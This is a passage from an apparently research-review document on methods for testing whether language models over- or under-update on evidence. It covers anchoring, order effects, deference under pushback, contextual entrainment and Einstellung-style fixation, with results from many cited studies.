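A second approach uses outcomes in place of known error rates. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models biological hypotheses followed by up to 16 experimental results, and recorded each change of belief in log-odds. If a model multiplies its odds on certain hypotheses by ten, those hypotheses should turn out true at ten times the odds of hypotheses that started at the same belief and whose odds the model left unchanged. If the ratio is only five, the model overreacted, and its slope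 on their measure is about 0.7. A slope of 1 means the model updated by the right amount, and a slope above 1 means it updated too little. A model that always made 45% of the warranted change in log-odds would have a slope of about 2.2.

Igoe and colleagues tested open models alongside Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that models tended to overreact to evidence, whereas generally stubborn models would underreact. But the slope averages over evidence for and against each hypothesis, and the researchers did not first argue the models into a view, so the result doesn't show how models treat evidence against a frame they have adopted.

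### Two tests that need no correct answer

Many real problems have no answer key. Even where one exists, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, object that a model's ability to solve the task confounds any consistency test built on right answers. Two tests avoid the key altogether. (The Martingale Score, a number for how far a starting belief predicts the direction of its later change, is another label-free measure.)

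The order-swap test presents the same evidence in a different order. Suppose a model gives an explanation a probability of 0.5, then reads one report that favours it by a factor of six and another that counts against it by the same factor. The two reports cancel, so the model should finish at 0.5 whichever it reads first. If it finishes at 0.65 when the favourable report comes first and at 0.35 when it comes last, the first report has counted for too much.

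In people, this pattern is called the primacy effect. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites classic work by Hogarth and Einhorn showing that people sometimes overweight early evidence and sometimes late evidence. Only overweighting early evidence resembles entrenchment, so a tester has to record the direction of the difference as well as its size. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave the same observations in several orders to a language model and to a standard statistical model. The statistical model always finished in the same state, but the language model's final state could depend on the order.

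Because the evidence is identical in both orders, a difference in the model's answers can't come from the strength of the evidence or from what the model knew beforehand, but it can come from uncertainty. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 models or model versions on multiple-choice questions with the options reordered. The share of questions on which the chosen option changed fell steeply as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95), and the changes clustered where a model's top two options were close. Reordering options isn't the same as reordering evidence, but the problem probably carries over. A more accurate model may look less swayed by order because it is unsure on fewer questions, so the comparison should use questions on which both models begin equally unsure.

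Order can also carry information. A later entry in an incident log may supersede an earlier one, and a model that gives the later entry more weight is reading the log correctly. The reports should therefore be undated and independent.

The fresh-copy test compares two copies of the same model. One reads a framing or commits to an answer before receiving the evidence, and the other receives only the evidence. If the first ends with a confidence of 0.8 in an answer and the second with 0.6, the earlier text accounts for the difference.

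Kumaran (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used a related design, in which a researcher obtains a model's confidence without leaving it any memory of its first judgement. This is impossible with people, because they remember what they chose. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview (an early reasoning model) all became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and resisted changing it. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, so both errors again occurred in the same model.

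Deleting selected text from a conversation can show which part of it lowers a model's performance. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on tasks stated in one message and on the same tasks revealed piece by piece. Performance was an average of 39% lower when the tasks were revealed piece by piece, partly because models guessed at missing details early and then relied on those guesses. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated the comparison on mathematics problems and found that deleting the model's own earlier replies partly restored performance. Those replies therefore caused the part of the loss that was recovered, and receiving the problem in pieces presumably caused the rest.

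The fresh copy needs all the legitimate information that the first copy had. A user who says that the bug is in the contract may know something relevant, in which case the framing is evidence and should shift the answer. The first copy also reads more text, and length alone can hurt performance. A third copy that reads a neutral passage of the same length would control for that.

Noise affects both tests. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that a model's probabilities fluctuate when someone asks it the same question repeatedly. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single inferred degree of belief predicts a model's answers better as overall capability rises. A weaker model may therefore show larger gaps between orders or copies just because its answers are noisier. Running each condition several times shows how much identical runs differ, and only a gap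 larger than that should count as a result.

Measuring can also change the result. When *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) asked models to state their confidence with each answer, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3-70B became much easier to persuade on one set of questions, and Mistral 7B became much harder. One precaution is to ask each question in a separate conversation, as *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) does, so that no earlier answer can influence a later one.

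### Belief-consistency

Some models defer more readily than others, and the right amount of deference may depend on the task. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* therefore requires only belief-consistency, meaning that a model should not, on average, defer more often when it is more confident. A model can meet this requirement whether it defers often or rarely.

Pal and colleagues tested this requirement on the same seven models. Each model answered questions on code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. The researchers then told it its answer was incorrect, without giving a reason, and recorded whether it kept the answer. They measured confidence separately, from the probability the model assigned to its answer being true. For three open models, they also sampled 100 new answers to each question and counted how many agreed with the original.

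They sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence, found how often the model kept its answer in each band, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. A score of +1 means the model kept its answer more often in each band than in the one below it, and −1 means the reverse. The table gives each model's average score from the first confidence measure, along with two other results from the same experiment.

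| Model | Belief-consistency | Share of answers kept | Kept when right minus kept when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.879 | 0.661 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.689 | 0.165 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.761 | 0.655 | 0.177 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.563 | 0.615 | 0.146 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.436 | 0.576 | 0.336 |
| Mistral Small | 0.421 | 0.626 | 0.179 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.388 | 0.167 |

GPT-4o mini was the most consistent model but was barely more likely to keep its right answers than its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only moderately consistent but showed the largest difference between the two. This can happen because a rank correlation ignores the size of a difference. A model that kept 90.0% of its answers in the lowest confidence band and 90.9% in the highest, rising by a tenth of a point per band, would score a perfect +1 while keeping nearly all its answers. A model can also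 be confident in a wrong answer, and consistency then requires it to keep that answer.

The score also depends heavily on how one measures confidence. On the factual questions, Llama scored −0.891 with the first method and +0.636 with repeated answers. A tester who used only one method could have called the same behaviour almost perfectly inconsistent or fairly consistent, depending on the method.

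Across all seven models, accuracy correlated only weakly (0.24) with belief-consistency on the first measure. The models differ in size, training and age all at once, so this correlation doesn't isolate any one kind of capability. Comparisons within a model family are a little more informative. In both available pairs, the stronger model (GPT-4o compared with GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with Flash) was slightly less consistent but distinguished better between its right and wrong answers. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason to report the last column whenever correct answers are available.

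### What probabilities miss

All these measures track the probability of an explanation the model is already considering, but a frame also determines which explanations it considers. In the ZooKeeper example, suppose a model gives 70% to a synchronisation fault and 30% to an election fault, and never considers the shutdown routine, where the fault really is. It then finds a log entry that is six times as likely under a shutdown fault as under either of the other two. Because the entry is equally likely under the two faults it is considering, the model correctly follows Bayes' rule and keeps its 70% and 30%, but it misses the evidence for a shutdown fault.

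A multiple-choice test can't detect whether a model failed to think of the right explanation, because the options supply it. The tester has to let the model work in its own words and record whether it names any explanations outside its first framing, and whether the right one is among them. If the right one never appears, the tester can suggest it without arguing for it. A model that then checks the suggestion had failed to think of it, while a model that dismisses it without looking at the evidence is entrenched in its first framing.

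## Testing for anchors in the prompt and in earlier text

Anchoring is the easiest kind of attachment to a starting point to measure, because an irrelevant number shouldn't affect a model's answer at all. If a tester mentions in the prompt that a slot machine stopped on 64 and then asks how old Gandhi was when he died, any consistent shift towards 64 is an error, whatever his true age. With relevant evidence, a tester normally has to know how much the answer should have changed. But in an anchoring test the starting point comes from the prompt, so the test doesn't show how firmly a model holds to a frame of its own.

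### The paired-prompt test

The tester writes a control version of a question and an otherwise identical treatment version that adds an irrelevant number or wording. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester collects many answers to each version and compares the averages.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built a large collection of such pairs. In their anchoring items, both versions ask for an estimate, but the treatment first asks the model to compare the quantity with a given number. The model answers by picking one of 11 options on a percentage scale. *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, by Obada Kraishan, takes 30 items from this collection and gives each a signed score:

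*s* = *k* × (*T* − *C*) ÷ (*n* − 1)

*C* and *T* are the average option numbers in the control and the treatment, and *n* is the number of options. The factor *k* is +1 or −1, whichever makes a positive score mean a shift in the direction the bias predicts for people.

Suppose an item asks what share of a firm's customers will renew their contracts, with options from 0% (option 1) to 100% (option 11). In ten runs of the control, the model picks 60% eight times and 70% twice, which gives an average option number of 7.2. The treatment first asks whether the share is above or below 90%. Now the model picks 70% twice and 80% eight times, for an average of 8.8. The anchor is high, so *k* is +1 and the score is

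*s* = (8.8 − 7.2) ÷ 10 = +0.16

If the anchor had been 20% and the average had fallen to 5.6, *k* would be −1 and the score would again be +0.16.

This score doesn't account for how far the anchor was from the model's own estimate. In the example, the average moved 16 of the 28 percentage points between 62% and 90%. A model that said 85% in the control could move only five points to reach the anchor, so it would score at most about 0.05 even if it repeated the anchor exactly. Two equally suggestible models can therefore get different scores because their control estimates differ, which is a problem when one of them is more capable and makes better first estimates.

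An anchoring index avoids this by comparing the shift with the distance between two anchors. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gives the model a high anchor in one version and a low anchor in another, and calculates

index = (ln *E*ₕ − ln *E*ₗ) ÷ (ln *A*ₕ − ln *A*ₗ)

where *E*ₕ and *E*ₗ are the model's estimates after the high anchor *A*ₕ and the low anchor *A*ₗ. If anchors of 180 and 80 produce estimates of 130 and 110, the index is 0.17 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.21. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors.

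### Anchoring and thinking time

Kraishan's 30 items cover six biases, with five for each bias. Seven models from four companies answered every version ten times, for 12,350 calls in all. The table gives the average signed score for each bias.

| Bias | In people | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls an estimate | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing effect | Wording the same outcomes as gains or losses changes the choice | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
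| Loss aversion | A loss counts for more than an equal gain | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | Evidence for an existing belief gets more weight | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation of commitment | Past investment keeps a failing course going | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | Things that come easily to mind seem more likely | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans, and it did so in every model, from about 0.11 in the Qwen3 thinking model to 0.20 in the ordinary version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The framing effect, which concerns only the wording of a choice and is therefore narrower than a model's frame, went in the opposite direction. An unsigned score would have shown only that wording mattered, and a score that counted only human-like shifts would have made the models look resistant to the framing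 effect.

Confirmation bias and escalation of commitment are closer to entrenchment than anchoring is, and on both, all seven models tended in the opposite direction from humans. With five items per bias, neither reversal was statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. Still, these results are a reason not to treat a high anchoring score as a sign of general entrenchment.

Kraishan then compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning counterpart. The reasoning models' scores were larger in absolute value by an average of 0.031, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = .157). This average combines two kinds of comparison. For Claude and GPT-5.1, Kraishan compared the same model with thinking switched on and off. For DeepSeek and Qwen, he compared a reasoning model with a separate non-reasoning model, so training differed as well.

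The average also covers all six biases, five of which mostly appeared in reverse, so it is weak evidence about anchoring. Anchoring was in fact weakest in a reasoning model and strongest in a non-reasoning one.

More thinking time did not reliably reduce any of the biases. However, the models thought much less than the settings suggest. Kraishan asked for limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and then counted how many tokens each model actually used:

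| Model | Thinking off | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not possible | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 thinking | not possible | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its token limits but used far fewer tokens than the larger ones allowed. GPT-5.1 used the same small number whatever the limit, and the other two models often ignored it. Only the Claude results come close to testing the effect of thinking time, and they cover a range from zero to about 800 tokens. Qwen3, which thought the longest, averaged at most about 3,400 tokens on any item, so the study can't show what a model would do with tens of thousands.

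One small change to the prompt did reduce anchoring slightly. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, the average score fell by 0.015, which is about a tenth of the effect. It fell on all five anchoring items and in five of the seven models, but the result was not statistically significant (*p* = .057). Five items are very few for such a test. If one only counts how many items moved in the right direction, five out of five gives *p* = .063, so even perfect agreement could not have reached the usual threshold of .05. More runs of the same five items wouldn't solve this, because the uncertainty is about whether other items would behave the same way. (The same data can be used to work out how many items a larger comparison needs.)

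### Results in favour of capability

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases and found that larger models were generally less susceptible. Psychologists helped to write 220 scenarios, and the researchers varied the details and the amount of guidance in each, which produced more than 2.8 million answers. They scored resistance as the share of answers that did not show the bias. These are the anchoring scores for three families, by number of parameters:

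| Family | 0.5–1 billion | 3–4 billion | 7–8 billion | 12–14 billion | 32 billion | 70–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.563 | 0.562 | 0.580 | 0.703 | 0.723 | 0.761 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.643 | 0.535 | 0.542 | | | 0.664 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.651 | 0.559 | | 0.613 | | |

Resistance rises with size in all three families from 3 billion parameters upwards. The smallest Llama and Gemma models don't fit this pattern and score close to the 70-billion-parameter Llama. This may be because the scoring counts irrelevant answers as resistance, so a model too weak to follow the scenario can still score high.

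The same data offer little evidence that reasoning training weakens anchoring. QwQ-32B scored 0.776, compared with 0.723 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. But Knipper and colleagues also tested six Qwen and Llama models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Three had higher anchoring resistance than ordinary models of the same family and size, and three had lower. The researchers saw a clear gain from reasoning only on the framing effect, where Kraishan's signed scores suggest that models may have overcorrected rather than become neutral.

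Newer models didn't always score higher than their predecessors either. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.808, up from its predecessor's 0.683, but Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly below Llama 3.1 70B.

Reasoning models did better in a test of bargaining. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model sell an item to another, with 322 negotiations in each condition. In the anchored condition, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. They measured the harm to the buyer by the drop in its utility, which is 1 at its target price and 0 at the highest price it should accept.

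In one negotiation over an apartment, the buyer wanted to pay $1,530 and the researchers' formula put the highest acceptable price at $2,244. Without the instruction, the seller opened at $2,550 and the two settled on $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled on $2,450. The buyer's utility was (2,244 − 2,150) ÷ 714 = 0.13 in the first case and (2,244 − 2,450) ÷ 714 = −0.29 in the second, a fall of 0.42. The average falls for four buyers were:

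| Buyer | Fall in utility | Fall when told of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5, the model it is based on, with or without a warning. The other reasoning model, o1, did better than GPT-4o only with a warning. But both reasoning models also got better prices than their counterparts when there was no anchor, so they may just be better bargainers. An opening price also usually carries some information about what the seller will accept, unlike a slot machine's number.

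### Confidence and resistance

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict anchoring. They tested six Llama and Qwen models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the slot-machine sentence and 50 factual questions with nine possible answers each. Before adding an anchor, they recorded the probability each model gave its most probable answer, as a measure of confidence, and how far its average estimate was from the truth. They then added the anchor and measured how much probability moved between the nine answers.

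More confident models moved less, by about 0.04 for each standard deviation increase in confidence. Accuracy made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for confidence. The link between confidence and movement was stronger in post-trained models than in models trained only to predict text.

Part of this link is probably arithmetic, because the same change in log-odds moves a high probability less than a middling one. Probability can also move without moving towards the anchor. In the instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions), low anchors moved the estimate in the expected direction only 50 to 64% of the time, little better than chance. High anchors did so 78 to 86% of the time and had a stronger effect overall.

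Still, if a larger or newer model is more confident, it should resist anchors better whether or not its confidence is justified.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when model size and reasoning training are considered separately. Knipper and colleagues found that larger models resist anchors better, while Kraishan did not test this because the study had no series of models of increasing size. The two studies' anchoring scores for reasoning training are about equally mixed. Both studies conflict more with the negotiation experiment than with each other.

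The difference between the tasks may explain that conflict. A buyer has a target price, so it can use extra thought to work out what a high opening offer would cost and return to its target. In Kraishan's scenarios, the model has to make judgements such as how a business quantity will turn out. Thinking longer about such a question may not give it an independent figure to weigh against the anchor.

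Anchoring also depends heavily on what a model already knows. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found a typical anchoring index of exactly 0 on well-known facts, but between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. The model stuck to the memorised value when it knew the answer and more or less repeated the anchor when it didn't.

Much of the benefit of size in factual tests could come from larger models having learned more facts. In one example, Knipper and colleagues mention that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's motorways and then ask how many people live in Florida. A larger model is more likely to have learned that the population is over 20 million, in which case it can answer without relying on the smaller number. Nobody can look up the answer to most of Kraishan's items, which may be why anchoring persisted in every model.

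Newer models can be harder to test for anchoring because they know more of the answers. In late 2026, Jhang tested several of them on 50 factual questions, using anchors that were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew too many of the answers in a preliminary screening, so Jhang did not count their anchoring results as formal tests. When the prompt described the anchor as a random number, the average anchoring index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It was 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with about 120 billion parameters, and 0.946 for Qwen3-8B with its thinking switched off. These last two models differ in size, training and knowledge, and the experiment can't show which of these differences caused the gap.

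As a remedy, Jhang also tried asking for five estimates with weights and taking their average. This reduced Qwen3-8B's index to 0.338 but raised that of gpt-oss-120b to 0.197, so a remedy that helps a weak model may harm a stronger one.

The anchor may also be informative, in which case using it may be sensible. Someone who asks whether a share is above or below 90% usually has a reason to mention 90%, and when the quantity is invented, the anchor is the only information available. Jhang separates informative from uninformative anchors by presenting the same number once as the output of a random generator and once as a figure from a reliable source. A model with good judgement should respond more to the second, unless it already knows the answer. Jhang describes *AnchorBench*, by Borjigin and colleagues (2026), as separating plausible from irrelevant anchors in a similar way.

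Older results don't fit any of these explanations neatly. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Jhang, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found weaker anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) reported that stronger GPT models were consistently biased. When they compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 151 of 162 differences between answers given high and low hints went in the direction of the hint. Because this count includes only the direction of each difference, it can stay high even when the differences get smaller.

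A fair comparison would use quantities that all the models can roughly estimate but none has memorised. It would also match models on their confidence before the anchor appears. Few existing tests do either.

### The pull of earlier text

Words can act much as anchors do. Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to favour a word just because it appeared earlier in the text. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how it changes with size. They asked models to complete factual sentences such as "The capital of Germany is" and placed different text in front:

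| Earlier text | Example | Word it might favour |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich |
| Related fact | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | Paris |
| Irrelevant fact | The water is warm. | warm |
| Random word | Calculator. | Calculator |

For each word, they compared the model's raw score (its logit) with and without the earlier text. They did this for seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and fitted a curve of the form

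*E* = *a* × *N*ᵇ

where *E* is the boost to the word and *N* the number of parameters. For false claims, *b* was −0.33, so a model ten times larger gave the false answer slightly less than half the boost. For random words it was +0.22, so the boost grew by about two thirds with each tenfold increase in size. Related facts (−0.14) and irrelevant facts (+0.09) fell in between. The Pythia models, a separate family of up to 12 billion parameters, showed the same split.

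From the smallest Cerebras model to the largest, the logit boost from a false claim fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a boost of 9.69 makes a word about 16,000 times more likely relative to a word whose score hasn't changed, a boost of 2.30 makes it about ten times more likely, and a boost of 1.97 about seven times. A sevenfold increase rarely matters for a word like "calculator", which had almost no chance of being the answer, but it could matter for a number that was already plausible.

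Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from their input and at filtering out statements that conflict with what they know. Filtering has the stronger effect when the text makes a claim, but it doesn't apply to a random word, which contradicts nothing the model knows.

Larger models' resistance to false claims helps accuracy, but it is ambiguous evidence of entrenchment. A larger model that still answers Berlin when a prompt says Munich is right to do so, but the same resistance would be a fault if the prompt correctly reported a change since training. The experiment used only false contradictory claims, so it measures something like the wrongful change rate and doesn't measure anything comparable to the correction rate.

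These models also differ greatly from current ones. The largest has 13 billion parameters, and none has had any post-training. The opposite trends are good evidence about size among small text predictors, but extending the curves to a model hundreds of times larger would be guesswork, particularly since post-training changes how confidence relates to anchoring in the models Owusu and Feldman tested.

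In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested twelve more recent models on a more practical task. The models judged whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. Each item appeared once on its own and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 questions and answers. These earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

Across 84,088 calls, the history changed the most common answer in 15.3% of the combinations tested. Five earlier exchanges had as much effect as fifty. The effect was more than twice as large on items where the model had been very uncertain without the history. Owusu and Feldman found a similar pattern for anchors.

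Temkit concludes that larger models are usually harder to sway. The effect sizes below are the average shift divided by its standard deviation:

| Company | Smaller model | Effect size | Larger model | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Nano | −0.34 | GPT-5.2 | −0.17 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.22 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.17 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.18 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.27 |

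Only the OpenAI difference is convincing, and those two models differ in generation as well as size. The Anthropic difference is within the margin of error. The Gemini difference is in the opposite direction, but Temkit made only 990 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8,190 to most of the other models. Pro also had to use a small amount of thinking, which Temkit had switched off for Flash.

The effect sizes are also hard to interpret because each one averages over all three kinds of history. The average shift was −0.113 after mostly "no" answers and +0.053 after mostly "yes" answers, so the two partly cancel. The meaning of the sign is unclear too. Under Temkit's formula, a positive score means the model moved towards the majority answer in its history, but the discussion of the results treats negative scores as conformity. In a follow-up on code review with GPT-4.1 Nano and the small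 model Llama 3.2 3B, both kinds of one-sided history made "yes" more likely.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but weaker evidence that models follow them. For the same reason, the smaller figure for GPT-5.2 can't establish that larger models are less influenced by their earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues filled a model's history with its own mistakes and found that size didn't help, but reasoning models were unaffected. Temkit capped answers at 100 tokens, which left little room to test whether reasoning would help here too. Starting a new conversation for each item is the simplest remedy, and it works whatever the direction of the effect.

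### Anchors inside the model

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* looks for the parts of a model that carry an anchor's influence to its answer. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman gave two Qwen2.5 and two Llama 3.1 models 100 questions with nine possible answers each, and put the same slot-machine sentence before each question. In the control version, they replaced the number with a string of Xs to keep the prompt the same length. For each pair of prompts, they measured how much the number reduced the right answer's lead over the answer that matched the anchor.

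A model of this kind is a stack of layers, each passing information to later ones. The researchers ranked the connections between components by how much they estimated each one contributed to the lost lead. To check the ranking, they set the top connections to their state without the number, left everything else as it was with the number, and measured how much of the lead came back.

Anchoring depended more on many connections than on a few biased components. Many of the important connections ran between attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. These connections were mostly in the earlier layers of the Llama models and in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. Low and high anchors worked through largely the same connections, with about two thirds of the top 5% in common. Connections that the researchers identified using low anchors also worked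 almost as well for high anchors.

Instruction tuning changed these routes. For low anchors, keeping the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model restored 92% of the lost lead, while keeping the connections that ranked highest in the instruction-tuned version restored only 29%. Instruction tuning also strengthened the effect of both low and high anchors in Qwen, but in Llama it strengthened the effect of low anchors and weakened that of high ones.

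All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show how the pathways change with size. It does suggest that a developer who weakened anchoring by altering particular connections would have to recheck the fix after any further post-training.

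## Testing whether a model falls back on the familiar version of a problem

A model's training gives it expectations about a problem, in addition to any anchor the tester puts in the prompt. To test how strongly these expectations affect its answers, a tester can change one condition of a problem the model knows well so that the usual answer is wrong. In one old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last "Friday" to "Monday", which removes the puzzle because three days after Friday is Monday. If a model still brings up the horse, it is answering the original riddle instead of the changed one.

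Psychologists call fixation on a habitual solution, as in the chess studies, the Einstellung effect.

### Ruling out misreading and inability

A wrong answer suggests fixation only if it is the answer to the original problem, so other errors and refusals should be counted separately. Even the original answer can have other causes. The model may have overlooked the changed word, or it may be unable to solve the new problem and fall back on the closest answer it knows.

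The tester can disguise the altered problem to check whether the model is able to solve it. The disguise keeps the problem's logic and changes everything that recalls the original. For example, the cowboy could become a nurse who arrives at a clinic on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Monday. The tester can check for misreading by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to restate the conditions. The fair measure is then how often the model gives the old answer to the altered problem, counting only cases where it solves the original, solves the disguised version and restates the change correctly.

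Suppose a model gives the old answer to 30 of 100 altered problems. It passes all three checks on 75 of the 100, including 15 of the 30 where it gave the old answer. Its fixation rate is then 15 out of 75, or 20%. The other 15 old answers may have a different cause. None of the tests below includes all three checks.

### New values for familiar constants

In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) told 19 models to use new values for 15 constants, such as π and the speed of light, and new definitions of common units, such as a minute of 100 seconds. The new value of π could be close to the real one (4.5), far from it (500) or impossible (−10). In other versions, they gave π the value of another constant, either one of similar size or Planck's constant, which is more than 30 orders of magnitude smaller.

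Each constant came with questions at three levels of difficulty. With π redefined as 500, they work out as follows:

| Question | Usual answer | Answer with the new value |
|---|---|---|
| What is the first digit of π? | 3 | 5 |
| What is π multiplied by 3? | 9.42 | 1,500 |
| What is the Earth's surface area? | 510 million km² | 81 billion km² |

The last answer comes from the formula 4π*r*², with a radius of 6,371 km: 4 × 500 × 6,371² is about 81 billion.

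The next table covers the hardest questions, with each constant replaced by one of a very different size. The models answered in their own words, without worked examples. The counts are out of 15.

| Model | Right before the change | Old answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 7 |
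| Mistral Large (123B) | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 | 6 |

In both the Llama and Mistral families, larger models gave the old answer more often. Given four options that included the old answer, the largest Llama picked it 14 times out of 15.

According to the paper's abstract, performance degrades with scale, but the results are more mixed. Larger models gave more old answers, but they also gave more correct answers under the new values. Both can rise because smaller models give more answers that are wrong in other ways. A model that can't work out the original answer is also unlikely to give it. As a share of the questions each Llama model originally got right, old answers still rise with model size, from 38% to 42% to 73%, but each percentage is based on only 8 to 12 questions. Mistral Large gave the old answers more often after the values changed than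 on the original questions, where they were correct, so the counts are clearly noisy.

The trend also depends on the question. When the new values were impossible, the largest Llama never gave the old first digit. Most of its old answers came on questions with several steps, and some of those are ambiguous. Redefining π doesn't change the size of the Earth, so a model asked for the Earth's surface area could reasonably answer 510 million km², although the expected answer with π set to −10 is a negative area.

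Stringli and colleagues also report that larger models show more false confidence, meaning that these models refuse less often. Among Llama's completely wrong answers, the share that were refusals fell with model size, from 56% to 39% and then 1%. In the Mistral family, it rose from 7% to 18%, then fell to 16%. Even where refusals fell, this is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the user had asked the model to accept the new value.

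Size and model generation seem to have opposite effects here. Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew more of the original answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell back on them less often, and never did so in the two hardest versions of the units test. Turning on its thinking mode made little further difference.

The redefinition task derives from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest in which McKenzie and colleagues collected tasks that models do worse on as they get better at predicting text. One cause they identified was strong priors, meaning that a model relies on what it learned in training instead of following the prompt.

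### Clinical cases built to mislead

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions meant to trigger the Einstellung effect. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which in exam questions often leads to bleeding in the brain. But this patient has no brain, so that answer is impossible. Another asks about measuring blood pressure in a patient with amputated limbs. OpenAI's o1 proposed a special forehead cuff, which doesn't exist.

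Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 50%) and o1 (48%). The models date from 2024, or around the start of 2025 for R1, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. R1 is the reasoning counterpart of V3, and the two-point gap between them suggests that reasoning training made little difference. Accuracy generally rose with size in the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI families. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model scored lower than the 70-billion-parameter one, possibly because the researchers used a compressed version of the larger model. Larger models were also better calibrated, though still overconfident, which counts against the idea that false confidence rises with size.

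To limit errors from missing knowledge, Kim and colleagues kept only questions that a majority of three physicians thought a medical graduate could reasonably answer. But they didn't pair each question with an ordinary version, so a wrong answer could still come from missing knowledge. They acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that the questions measure the Einstellung effect.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did use pairs of cases in *MedEinst*. In each of 5,383 cases, they replaced only the details that distinguish the correct diagnosis from its closest alternative, so that the alternative became correct. Their main measure is how often a model that diagnosed the original case correctly gives the same diagnosis for the altered one. GPT-5 did so 51.9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43.0%.

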